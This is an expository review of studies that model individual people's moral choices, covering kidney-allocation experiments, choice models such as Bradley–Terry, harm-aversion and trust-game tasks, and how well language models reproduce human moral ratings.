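Each question described two patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Study One gave four features of each patient: decades of life gained, number of child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and past serious crimes. Study Two gave five: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly hours of work after the transplant, and level of obesity. Participants answered 60 questions in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Boerstler and colleagues analysed everyone who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of the 82 in Study Two.

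Most questions paired two patients with randomly chosen features, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. A participant in Study Two could therefore face the same pair 20 times. The researchers reordered the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to recognise. They intended three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard.

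Stability, their measure of consistency, is the share of times a person chose whichever patient they chose more often. It can range from 50% to 100%.

| Repeated pairs | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0%, 99.5%, 98.9% | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Hard | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

Two of the supposedly hard pairs in Study One were fairly easy, with about 92% of all answers favouring the same patient. The hard pairs in Study Two did divide people. For each of them, between 15 and 23 participants chose the same patient every time, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any repeated pair.

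Stability directly estimates the noise ceiling for a pair, but the estimate is slightly too high, since even someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would have a stability of about 59% on average. Retest consistency is lower than stability. Judging from the averages and the spread between participants, two answers from the same person to a hard pair in Study Two would agree only about 79% to 82% of the time, somewhat less often than people repeat their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas.

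### The Bradley–Terry model and close calls

Carelessness does not seem to explain most of these changes. Participants had to confirm each choice in Study Two, and they went back to correct it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they gave their less usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one hard pair. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. The three hard pairs differed on all five features, but so did one of the easy pairs, and its stability was 99%.

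Boerstler and colleagues found more support for the idea that people waver when two patients are nearly equal by their own standards. To test this, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse comparisons between pairs. The model gives each option a score, and the difference between the scores determines how likely each option is to win. Here a patient's score is a weighted sum of their features, which gives

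log(P(A) / P(B)) = Σⱼ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ)

Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two patients' values on feature j, and βⱼ is the person's weight on it. The formula is the logistic choice rule with the utilities written out as sums. The table applies it to two real pairs from Study Two, using the weights of an invented person who ignores obesity and working hours.

| Feature | Weight | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B |
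|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Elderly dependents | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | | 7.8 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

In the easy pair, patient A scores 4.8 higher, and this person has a 99% chance of choosing A. In the hard pair, the scores are equal, so the person would choose each patient half the time. Someone whose weight on dependents was 2.8 instead of 1.8 would choose A in the hard pair 73% of the time. The real participants chose A 99.7% of the time in the easy pair and 52.9% of the time in the hard pair.

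Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that answers to the hard pairs were more stable when a pair's two scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Part of this result may be circular, because they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs (up to 120 of the 600 in Study Two). If someone wavers on a pair that appears 20 times, the fitted weights will tend to bring its two scores closer together.

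In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by estimating each person's weights without using their answers to six repeated pairs. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, and each patient was described by eight features. Answers to the repeated pairs were still significantly less stable when the weights made the two patients nearly equal. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time.

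This makes questionnaires harder to design. An answer about two very unequal patients reveals little about a person's weights, because almost any plausible weights would predict it. Answers about closely matched patients are the most informative, but also the noisiest.

A small difference in scores can also mean either indifference or conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates indifference with a choice between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag, and conflict with a choice between saving your mother and a thousand strangers. People who must choose may answer inconsistently in both situations. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which neither state has any effect on behaviour beyond random noise. In their simulations, letting people say they could not decide considerably reduced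 the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. Such answers are hard to predict, though. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), training language models on people's kidney decisions increased both their agreement with people and how often they expressed indecision, but they still made errors about when indecision was appropriate.

### How far two models of the same person disagree

The six repeated pairs are a tiny part of what participants judged. To use the rest of the data, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a participant's sessions and checked whether those models made the same predictions. They compared predictions for every possible pair of patients (6,561 pairs in Study One and 5.76 million in Study Two).

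They used two kinds of model for this. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as in the Bradley–Terry example. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

Two models can disagree simply because 60 answers are too few to fit either of them well. To measure this, the researchers simulated a perfectly consistent judge. In Study Two, the judge gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. If the patients have waited equally long, it compares them on elderly dependents, then life gained, then obesity and finally working hours, stopping at the first difference. The researchers gave the judge the same questions as the real participants and fitted models to its answers in the same way.

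| Average agreement between | Study One, forest | Study One, logistic | Study Two, forest | Study Two, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of different people | 75% | 80% | 73% | 78% |
| Models of one person's different sessions | 81% | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Models of the simulated judge's different sessions | 88% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

Models of the simulated judge disagreed on 10% to 12% of pairs, even though the judge was always consistent. Models of a real person disagreed on 15% to 20%. If fitting error was as large for real people as for the judge, it would account for roughly three fifths of the disagreement within a person. The other two fifths, between 5 and 9 percentage points, would come from people's own inconsistency. This split is approximate because a judge who considers one feature at a time may be easier or harder to model than a real participant.

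Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. Ordinary noise could also produce it, because someone with fixed weights who wavers on close pairs would give slightly different answers in each session. Models fitted to those answers would differ more than models of a judge who never wavers. A simulated judge with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would have been a better comparison.

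The researchers were also surprised that models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed only 5 or 6 percentage points more than models of different people. That comparison understates how much people differ, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less fitting error than models based on one session of 60 answers. If both comparisons had used single sessions, agreement between different people would probably have been lower and the gap wider. Agreement between different people also varied widely. In Study Two, the models of the two most similar participants agreed on 96% of pairs, while those of the two least similar agreed on about half, no more than chance.

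### Two-stage decision models

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues used the same data to test whether a model that more closely resembles how people think would better predict their answers. People often rely on heuristics, shortcuts that ignore some of the information to make a decision easier. A weighted sum cannot represent many of these.

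Their two-stage model begins with editing rules, which simplify or transform each feature. A person might ignore past crimes, reduce the number of dependents to "none" or "some", or count each extra year of life for less than the one before. The second stage adds up the edited values for each patient and compares the totals:

P(A) = σ(Σⱼ hⱼ(Aⱼ) − Σⱼ hⱼ(Bⱼ))

Here hⱼ is the editing rule for feature j, and σ is the logistic function. If every editing rule multiplies its feature by a weight, this becomes the weighted-sum model used above. A rule can also be a threshold. For dependents, it could set h(0) = 0 and h(1) = h(2) = 1, so that a second dependent adds nothing. One feature can also change the editing rules for the others. Each rule must run in a single direction, so more of a feature cannot first help a patient and then hurt them.

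Cousins and colleagues derive this form from assumptions about the choices. Swapping the patients' positions should not change the choice. The comparison of patients A and C should follow from the comparisons of A with B and B with C. The effect of changing two features should follow from the effects of changing each alone, except where one feature alters the rules for others. These assumptions are weaker than those behind a weighted sum, but people can still violate them.

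The researchers fitted each model separately to 15 people from Study One, who gave an average of about 383 usable answers each, and 40 from Study Two, who gave about 330. They then tested it on the 30% of answers they had held out. The third column of figures comes from five simulated people who used heuristics such as thresholds and counting the features in each patient's favour.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
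|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Random forest | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |
| Bradley–Terry | .90 | .78 | .77 |

The patients' features were random, so always predicting that a person would choose the patient on the left would be right about half the time. A high majority baseline therefore doesn't explain the high accuracies for real people.

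The low Bradley–Terry figure for Study Two is misleading because it comes from a version in which a neural network calculated each patient's score. The usual version, which uses weighted differences between the patients' features, is in the logistic regression row and scored .89. The neural network may have done worse because it had many more parameters to estimate from about 230 training answers.

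The two-stage model outperforms logistic regression by at most one percentage point for real people, compared with four points for simulated ones. Real participants may depend less on heuristics than the simulated people did, or their heuristics may seldom change the choice. In Study One, for example, a threshold at one dependent matters most when one patient has one dependent and the other has two. Only two ninths of random pairs fit that description, and in many of those the other features determine the choice regardless of the threshold.

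Participant P4 in the study by Cousins and colleagues is an example of what the editing rules can add. The two-stage model found that P4 cared most about dependents and alcohol, and hardly at all about crimes. Having one dependent rather than none mattered much more to P4 than having two rather than one. Life gained mattered only if a patient had no dependents, so the model gives little weight to which of two patients with dependents would live longer. Logistic regression identified the most important features but missed the threshold at one dependent and the interaction between dependents and life gained. A decision tree found both of those but missed that P4 ignored crimes.

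The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for the decision tree. The two-point advantage over logistic regression amounts to two or three answers in a test set of about 115, so it is weak evidence that P4 thinks the way the two-stage model describes. All three models also did far worse on P4 than they did on average for the other participants, so P4 may have been unusually inconsistent or may have followed a rule that none of the models can represent.

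Cousins and colleagues fitted every model to one person at a time, so their results don't show how much worse a pooled model would have been. How often different people's models agree gives a rough idea. Logistic models of two participants agree on about 78% to 80% of pairs. If a person's own model is right 90% of the time, whether or not the two models agree, a randomly chosen stranger's model would be right about 72% to 74% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's models tend to disagree on close pairs, where a person's own model is least reliable. A pooled model would probably do better than a stranger's. Keswani and colleagues did test a pooled model in their study of 404 people, and it made more errors than individual models in every group of participants. But it was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a better pooled model might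 narrow the gap.

### How close 90% is to the ceiling

Nobody has measured the noise ceiling for these test answers. Cousins and colleagues removed the six repeated pairs from their data because those pairs were not random, and participants normally saw each remaining pair only once.

The repeated pairs still help estimate the ceiling for random pairs. If random pairs were all as unstable as the hard pairs in Study Two, the ceiling would be about 87%. The two-stage model exceeded that, so random pairs must be easier on average than those hard pairs. If they were all as stable as the easy pairs, the ceiling would be about 99%. Boerstler and colleagues' average ceiling over all repeated pairs was 96.1% in Study One and 93.1% in Study Two. If random pairs had the same mixture of difficulty, an accuracy of 90% would be about 87% of the possible improvement over a coin toss in Study One and 93%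 in Study Two.

There is no particular reason to expect the same mixture, because the researchers chose the repeated pairs to be unusually easy or unusually hard. But they could make a better estimate of the ceiling without collecting new answers. The repeated pairs show how stability depends on the difference between two patients' scores. The researchers could use that relationship to calculate an expected stability for each random pair, then average the results.

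The ceiling also varies between people, so a single average accuracy describes few of them well. In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues' own random forests were 72% to 96% accurate, depending on the participant. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants by how stable their repeated answers were and how well the models from their different sessions agreed. The error rate of individual models was 16 percentage points higher for people below the median on both measures than for people above it on both. Part of this gap comes from how the groups were defined, because anyone whose answers are hard to model will have both models that disagree and a high error rate.

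Randomly splitting the data also makes the task easier than predicting future answers, because the training and test answers come from the same days. When Keswani and colleagues trained models on the first session and tested them on later ones, errors became more common over time. Their regression implies that the error rate rose by roughly two percentage points over the remaining sessions for the most consistent group and four for the least consistent. The five sessions took about eight days, so the changes could be much larger for an assistant that relied on someone's answers for years.

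### What people say about their decisions

A model can predict a person's answers accurately without reaching them the way the person does. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they think through these choices for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each interviewee discussed which features should count and then talked through three pairs of patients, two of them hard pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' experiment.

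Half of the interviewees described thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that losing a parent would be an enormous harm whether it happened to one child or two. Several had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and they counted a patient's time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years.

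How much a feature mattered often depended on the other features. One interviewee cared more about waiting time in the third pair of patients than in the second because the third pair were otherwise more alike. When some features favored one patient and some favored the other, some interviewees chose by a single prominent feature, and others gave each patient points. Many said that assigning weights came closest to what they were doing, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

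Four of the 20 changed their minds during the conversation. One first said that working hours should not count, then began using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and one who had chosen a patient with a dependent said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model trained only on choices would treat this choice the same as one made without hesitation.

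These descriptions may not accurately reflect how the interviewees decide. People can invent reasons after choosing, and the interviewers acknowledge that they could not check for unspoken considerations. In the 404-person study, participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and Keswani and colleagues compared these ratings with the influence inferred from the participants' choices. The mismatch was greatest among people who answered most consistently. They seemed to rely on very few features but reported that more mattered.

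### Matching answers and matching reasons

Knowing people's reasons has so far added little to predictions of more choices of the same kind, where a model may already be right 90% of the time. Editing rules improved accuracy by a point at most. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tested written reasons more directly in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked each participant about 40 questions about what a heart transplant system should achieve, such as how to balance deaths on the waiting list against survival after surgery, and invited participants to explain their answers. Language models that received both the answers and the explanations were no more accurate than a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers. These questions concerned the results of a whole system, so explanations might be more useful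 for predicting choices between patients.

Keswani and colleagues argue that reasons matter for trust as well as for accuracy. One of their interviewees said that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might not rank patients' needs as the interviewee would. A person who cannot follow how a model reached its decision also cannot tell whether a correct prediction was a coincidence.

Whether a model captures a person's reasons becomes important for its accuracy when the cases change. In Study One, no patient had more than two dependents. A weighted sum and a threshold can make nearly the same predictions in that range. But the weighted sum would give a patient with six dependents six times the credit of a patient with one, while the threshold would give both the same credit.

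Two people can also give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that the patient would not look after the new kidney. Others thought that people who had damaged their own health deserved lower priority. A model with one weight on alcohol could predict both groups equally well, because both would favour the patient who drank less. But if some of the patients described had been sober for ten years, the first group might stop counting the drinking against them, while the second might still count it.

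Some priorities may not appear in choices between two patients. Several interviewees worried about treating groups unfairly, for example by penalising obesity that was due to poverty. Someone with this concern may care about how often obese patients receive kidneys overall, which no single choice determines. Flanigan and Si prove that certain such priorities cannot be detected from answers about individual pairs, even by a researcher who knows that they might exist. A model could therefore predict every choice a person makes between two patients but, when applied to thousands of transplants, produce an overall allocation that the person would reject.

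## Choices with real money and real harm

The answers in those kidney studies had no real consequences for patients or participants. Other experiments pay people based on their choices, or lead them to believe that their choices will harm someone. Participants usually make the same kind of choice dozens of times with different amounts, which gives researchers enough data to fit a model to each person. However, many of the resulting accuracy figures measure how well a model reproduces the choices used to fit it, and few measure how well it predicts new ones.

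### The price of a shock

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 175 volunteers 172 choices each between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always received the money, while the shocks went to the volunteer in half of the trials and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one trial and the researchers carried out the volunteer's choice.

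The harm-aversion model gives the value of the more harmful option as

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person dislikes the shocks compared with how much they like the money. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. A version of the logistic choice rule turns V into a probability. The full model has three more numbers per person, one each for random errors, the steepness of the choice rule and the extra weight people give to losses.

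Suppose someone can earn an extra £8 by giving a stranger four more shocks. With money counted in pounds, a κ of 0.2 gives a value of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. If the steepness is 1 and there are no random errors, they accept 99.6% of the time. A κ of 0.8 gives 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6, and they accept 17% of the time. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* uses these two values of κ to simulate an antisocial and a prosocial peer. The value V is zero when each extra shock pays κ/(1 − κ) pounds, which is 25p for the antisocial peer and £4 for the prosocial one.

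The fitted models matched 84% of choices in one of Crockett and colleagues' two experiments and 85% in the other. The paper calls this correct prediction but describes no test on held-out choices. With only five fitted parameters for 172 choices, the models could not overfit much, so accuracy on new choices might be only slightly lower. How much the model contributes to the 84% is harder to judge, because the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice.

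On average, people demanded more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. In the first experiment, volunteers who took a placebo wanted 44p per shock to the stranger and 35p per shock to themselves. Crockett's group found the same pattern in an earlier study, *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* reports an independent replication.

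κ is only an exchange rate, so it cannot be used to tell whether people give extra weight to the stranger's pain or less weight to money earned by causing it. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that supports the second explanation. In people who were more reluctant to hurt the stranger than themselves, a brain region that responds to rewards reacted less to money earned from the stranger's shocks. Differences in how strongly people's brains responded to the pain did not predict this reluctance.

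### How long a price lasts

A single dose of a common antidepressant changed how much money people required to give a stranger an electric shock. In the first experiment, volunteers who took citalopram, which increases the activity of serotonin, required an average of 73p per shock. If the drug raised someone's price from 44p to 73p, a model fitted before the dose would wrongly predict that they would accept any offer in between. In the second experiment, levodopa, which increases dopamine, removed the average difference between people's aversion to hurting others and to hurting themselves. Both experiments compared groups, so they do not show how much any one person changed.

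They also don't show how much κ varies from week to week without drugs, because Crockett and colleagues tested each volunteer only once. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* fits κ separately to sessions before and after training. Correlating the two values among people who had no treatment in between would show how consistent κ is on retest. Even within a session, one κ per recipient may not be enough. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimates four for each person, with separate values for choices that involve gaining money and choices that involve losing it.

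Some evidence suggests that κ carries over to a different task. Yu and colleagues describe another study in which participants made their own choices about shocks and then rated how blameworthy other people's choices were. Blame rose with the extra pain and fell with the extra profit, and the strength of these effects depended on the participant's own κ. This result comes from a regression over the whole group, which does not test how accurately κ predicts any one person's ratings.

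### Repaying a stranger's trust

Two people may treat a stranger equally well for different reasons. In a trust game, an investor sends some of ten tokens to a trustee. The experimenter quadruples the tokens sent, and the trustee decides how many to return. Trustees often return half, perhaps because they dislike unequal outcomes or would feel guilty about disappointing the investor, who expects half.

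*The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019) varied the multiplier to separate these motives. The trustee knew whether it was two, four or six, and knew that the investor always believed it was four. The 57 trustees, all students in the Netherlands, played 80 rounds, each with a different investor. They were paid for one round and believed that the investor would be too, but only the trustees were actually paid.

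The table shows how many tokens each strategy returns when the investor sends all ten.

| Strategy | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 4 | Multiplier 6 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion: split the tokens equally | 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 (42%) |
| Guilt aversion: return what the investor expects | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 (9%) |
| Moral opportunism: follow the cheaper principle | 10 | 20 | 20 | 21 (37%) |
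| Greed: keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (12%) |

One equation covers all four strategies:

U = Θ × payoff − (1 − Θ) × min(guilt + Φ, inequity − Φ)

Payoff is the share of the multiplied tokens that the trustee keeps. Guilt grows with the gap between what the investor expects and what the trustee returns, and inequity grows as the final division becomes less equal. Because of the "min", only the smaller of the two moral penalties counts, so a person with a Φ of zero switches to whichever principle costs them less money to satisfy. A negative Φ favours guilt aversion and a positive one favours inequity aversion. Θ measures greed. Many participants were close to the boundary between two strategies, so their values of Θ and Φ describe them better than the strategy labels do.

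To test their model on new choices, Van Baar and colleagues divided each person's 76 usable rounds into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. The squared correlation between predicted and actual returns averaged 0.86, and the mean squared error was 5.37, or a typical error of about 2.3 tokens.

That is impressive for individual predictions, but part of it is easy to achieve because nearly everyone returns more when the investor sends more. A single model fitted to everyone could learn that too, but Van Baar and colleagues did not test one. They used the AIC to compare their model with simpler ones fitted to the same people. By their formula, the average difference in scores implies that the full model's squared error was about 16% lower than that of a model with only inequity aversion and a personal level of greed. Most of the success in predicting returns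 may therefore come from knowing how greedy a person is, and less from knowing which principle they follow.

In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, a 2020 follow-up by van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, 102 people played two blocks of 80 rounds, one with multipliers of two, four and six and the other with four, six and eight. Between blocks, estimates of Θ correlated at 0.95 and estimates of Φ at 0.66. The model assigned 74 people, or 73%, to the same strategy both times. With strategies about as common as in the table, around a third of people would match by chance. However, both blocks took place in one session, and the researchers did not retest anyone later.

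The follow-up's title refers to a different kind of stability, in the shares of people using each strategy. These were broadly similar across three samples, even when the researchers changed the game to draw attention to the investor's expectations. The shares could stay the same even if every individual changed strategy, provided the changes cancelled out. There is better evidence that greed is a personal trait, since Θ correlated at −0.68 with a separate measure of how generously people divide money. Once the researchers allowed for Θ, Φ did not correlate with that measure or with questionnaires about greed and guilt.

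### One person's pain or a group's

Unlike the trust game, the task in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires people to choose between victims, as a sacrificial dilemma does. Sixty-eight participants in South Korea decided whether one person or a group of three or four should hold a hand in painfully cold water, and for how long. For example, the choice might be between 120 seconds for one person and 60 seconds for each of three people.

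A utilitarian would make the single person suffer, because 120 seconds is less than the group's total of 180. Someone following the philosopher John Rawls would choose the group, so that nobody suffers for more than 60 seconds. In two thirds of the trials, one option was the default and would happen unless the participant pressed a button. Zoh and colleagues treated a general tendency to leave the default in place as Kantian, because it avoids actively harming anyone. In the CNI model, the same tendency would count as a preference for inaction.

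Participants made the Rawlsian choice 59% of the time. They did not generally prefer the default, but they chose the Rawlsian option more often when it was the default. The best-fitting model gives the advantage of choosing the group as

α(C₁ − C₂ + φ) − (1 − α)(N × C₂ − C₁)

C₁ is the single person's time in the water, C₂ is the time for each of the N people in the group, and α is the weight on protecting whoever suffers most. A negative φ means that the decision-maker will accept some extra suffering for the single person. Averaged across participants, α was about 0.95 and φ was about −10. With these values, the example gives 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 60 = 44.5, so the model predicts that the decision-maker will choose the group. If the single person faced only 70 seconds, the result would be −5.5, a slight preference for the single person. Individuals varied widely in φ.

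The paper describes the model as accurate because its predicted share of Rawlsian choices correlated at 0.99 with the observed share. This correlation measures how well the model reproduces the choices it was fitted to, and a high value is easy to get. If someone chose the group in 60% of trials, a model that gave every trial a 60% probability of that choice would match the share perfectly without distinguishing those trials from the rest.

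The preprint reports a more informative score, which estimates how well the model would predict a single choice left out of the fitting. If all 68 people answered all 150 trials, the score of 6,112 means the model gave people's actual choices an average (geometric mean) probability of about 74%. Without φ, the figure would be about 72%. The score may still overstate how well the model predicts choices, because every pair of options appeared three times with different defaults, so a left-out choice usually had two near-copies in the data. Those repetitions could also provide a rough measure of how often people contradict themselves.

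The suffering in this experiment was imaginary, but Zoh and colleagues told participants that the researchers might carry out one of their decisions on people in another study. Participants' average belief in this cover story was 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of them may have treated the task as hypothetical.

### Generosity when other people are selfish

*A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) reports four experiments with 575 people, all run without deception. One player could take a bonus of up to six points, but doing so left another player with none of the points they had earned. The researchers paid both players for a few randomly chosen decisions, at one Swiss franc per point.

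Leaving aside an adjustment for how the researchers worded the choice, their model gives the value of refusing the bonus as

bias + γμ × min(A, B) + γ(1 − μ)(B − b) − (1 − γ)b

A and B are the points the two players have earned, and b is the bonus. The bias is a general leaning towards generosity, γ is how much a person cares about outcomes other than their own gain, and μ determines whether that concern is for the total number of points or for the worse-off player. Suppose A is 6, B is 4 and b is 5, and two people both have a bias of zero and a γ of 0.9. The formula gives −1.4 for a person who cares only about the total (μ = 0), so they take the bonus, and 3.1 for a person who cares only about the worse-off player (μ = 1), so they refuse it.

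Lugrin and colleagues sorted people into four types by their fitted parameters. About 20% were selfish whatever the stakes, 25% were generous unless it cost too much, 39% mostly chose the larger total, and 16% mostly avoided harming the other player. The researchers compared models by estimating how well each would predict left-out data. That method is reasonable for choosing between models, but it does not show how often the chosen one would predict a particular person's next decision.

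In the largest experiment, 358 people made choices before and after learning how a selected group of earlier participants had behaved or what they had judged appropriate. Seeing mostly selfish behaviour reduced generous choices by 10.7 percentage points, while seeing mostly generous behaviour increased them by 6.5. Strict judgments increased generous choices by 5.4 points, and lenient ones reduced them by 2.8. Selfish examples had the largest effect on the people most concerned about harm, reducing their generous choices by 19.1 points. A model fitted to these people's earlier choices would have overestimated their generosity afterwards.

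Overall, 73% of people were still the same type afterwards. Some of the changes may be noise, because the experiment had no group that simply repeated the task. Even among people who saw lenient judgments, which had the smallest effect, 19% changed type.

### Whether judgments predict conduct

Lugrin and colleagues also asked participants how socially appropriate each action was. In the experiment where 72 people did both tasks, the group's average judgments accounted for 85% of the variation across situations in how often people acted generously. But a person's own average judgment of selfish acts barely correlated with how generously they behaved (r = −0.15, not significant). In the larger experiment, people who judged selfishness more harshly were somewhat more generous (r = −0.36), but this accounted for only 13% of the variation between people.

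These figures do not necessarily show hypocrisy. The researchers paid participants for giving the answer that most others in the session gave, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own view. Someone could know that others disapprove of taking the bonus and privately see nothing wrong with it. The weak correlation shows that people's knowledge of the norm poorly predicts whether they will follow it, but their own moral judgments might predict this better.

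In the best-known comparison of hypothetical answers with conduct, the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants in 2018 that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to one other mouse instead. About 84% of participants pressed it, while 66% of a separate group, who only imagined the situation, said they would. No mouse received a shock. Participants' answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button.

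The difference between 66% and 84% compares groups. If real stakes made everyone somewhat more willing to press, hypothetical answers could still identify the most reluctant people. The failure to predict individuals is therefore more important here, but one yes-or-no decision per person is a weak test. Suppose that 90% of people with utilitarian answers would press the button and 78% of everyone else would. With 100 people in each group, a study would fail to detect this difference about one time in three. Because most people in both groups would press, knowing someone's answers would not change the best guess about what they would do.

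Joshua Greene, who developed dual-process theory, and Dillon Plunkett replied in 2019 that trolley dilemmas are most useful for separating the mental processes behind moral judgments, not for forecasting behaviour. Their reply defends the dilemmas as a research tool but concedes much of the criticism about prediction. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises calling action in such dilemmas "utilitarian" and inaction "deontological", because doing so assumes that dual-process theory is right. In the mice experiment, a person who did not press the button might have objected to sacrificing one mouse or just hesitated too long.

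Moving from a story to a real decision often changes more than whether the consequences are real. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar setting that they could also recreate in the laboratory. The effect of the agent's role on people's judgments reversed in the new setting, even though the decisions were still hypothetical. Personal gain, which is absent when someone presses a button to spare five mice, adds another complication. *What we say and what we do* compares real and hypothetical versions of a choice between money for oneself and pain for someone else, to test the hypothesis that real money would tempt people to cause more harm.

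Yu and colleagues argue for studying judgments and decisions in the same setting, because a weak correlation between trolley answers and choices about shocks could just reflect how different the tasks are. The shock task would suit such a test. A researcher could ask people to imagine a hundred choices between money and a stranger's pain, fit a κ to each person's answers, and then predict their choices a week later, when the money and shocks are real. If real money lowered everyone's κ by the same amount, the predictions would overestimate people's generosity on average but still rank them correctly.

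## Rating everyday conduct from written descriptions

In the tasks with shocks, tokens and bonuses, every choice comes with numbers that a model can use directly. But most moral judgments are about acts that people describe in words, such as yelling at a waiter or promising to repay a friend sooner than you can. A model of these judgments has to turn the description into a rating, and researchers increasingly use language models for this step. Some systems predict a group's average rating of an act. Others predict one person's ratings, which is harder because those ratings include personal views and noise that cancel out in an average.

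### Predicting the average rating

The best-known result on average ratings comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took 464 scenarios from five published papers in which people had rated acts such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from being hit by a car. They showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 some acts with their ratings, then asked it to rate each of the others from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings. In the one dataset they broke down by gender and age, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

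That correlation of about 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks, because the acts range from torturing cats to rescuing people from danger. One of the five datasets contributed 144 of the scenarios, listed in three blocks of mostly good, mostly bad and mostly neutral acts. Giving every act the average human rating for its block would produce a correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings. A model could therefore do about as well on these scenarios by sorting acts into three groups, even if it could not tell a serious wrong from a minor one.

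Ratings that correlate highly with people's can also contain large errors. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises a later study of 60 situations, in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the same GPT-3.5 model and the newer GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the ChatGPT and human ratings differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts too high and bad acts too low. Dillion and colleagues' data contain similar exaggerations. People rated forgetting a wedding anniversary −0.76 on average, while GPT-3.5 rated it −2.45. People rated winning a weightlifting contest at the gym 0.41, while GPT-3.5 rated it 2.45.

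In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models respond to what a description means or only to its wording. They greatly changed the meaning of 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. The table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios before and after the change.

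| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "Shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | The neighbour becomes a mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | The things become food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
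| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information | "Broke" becomes "took" | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

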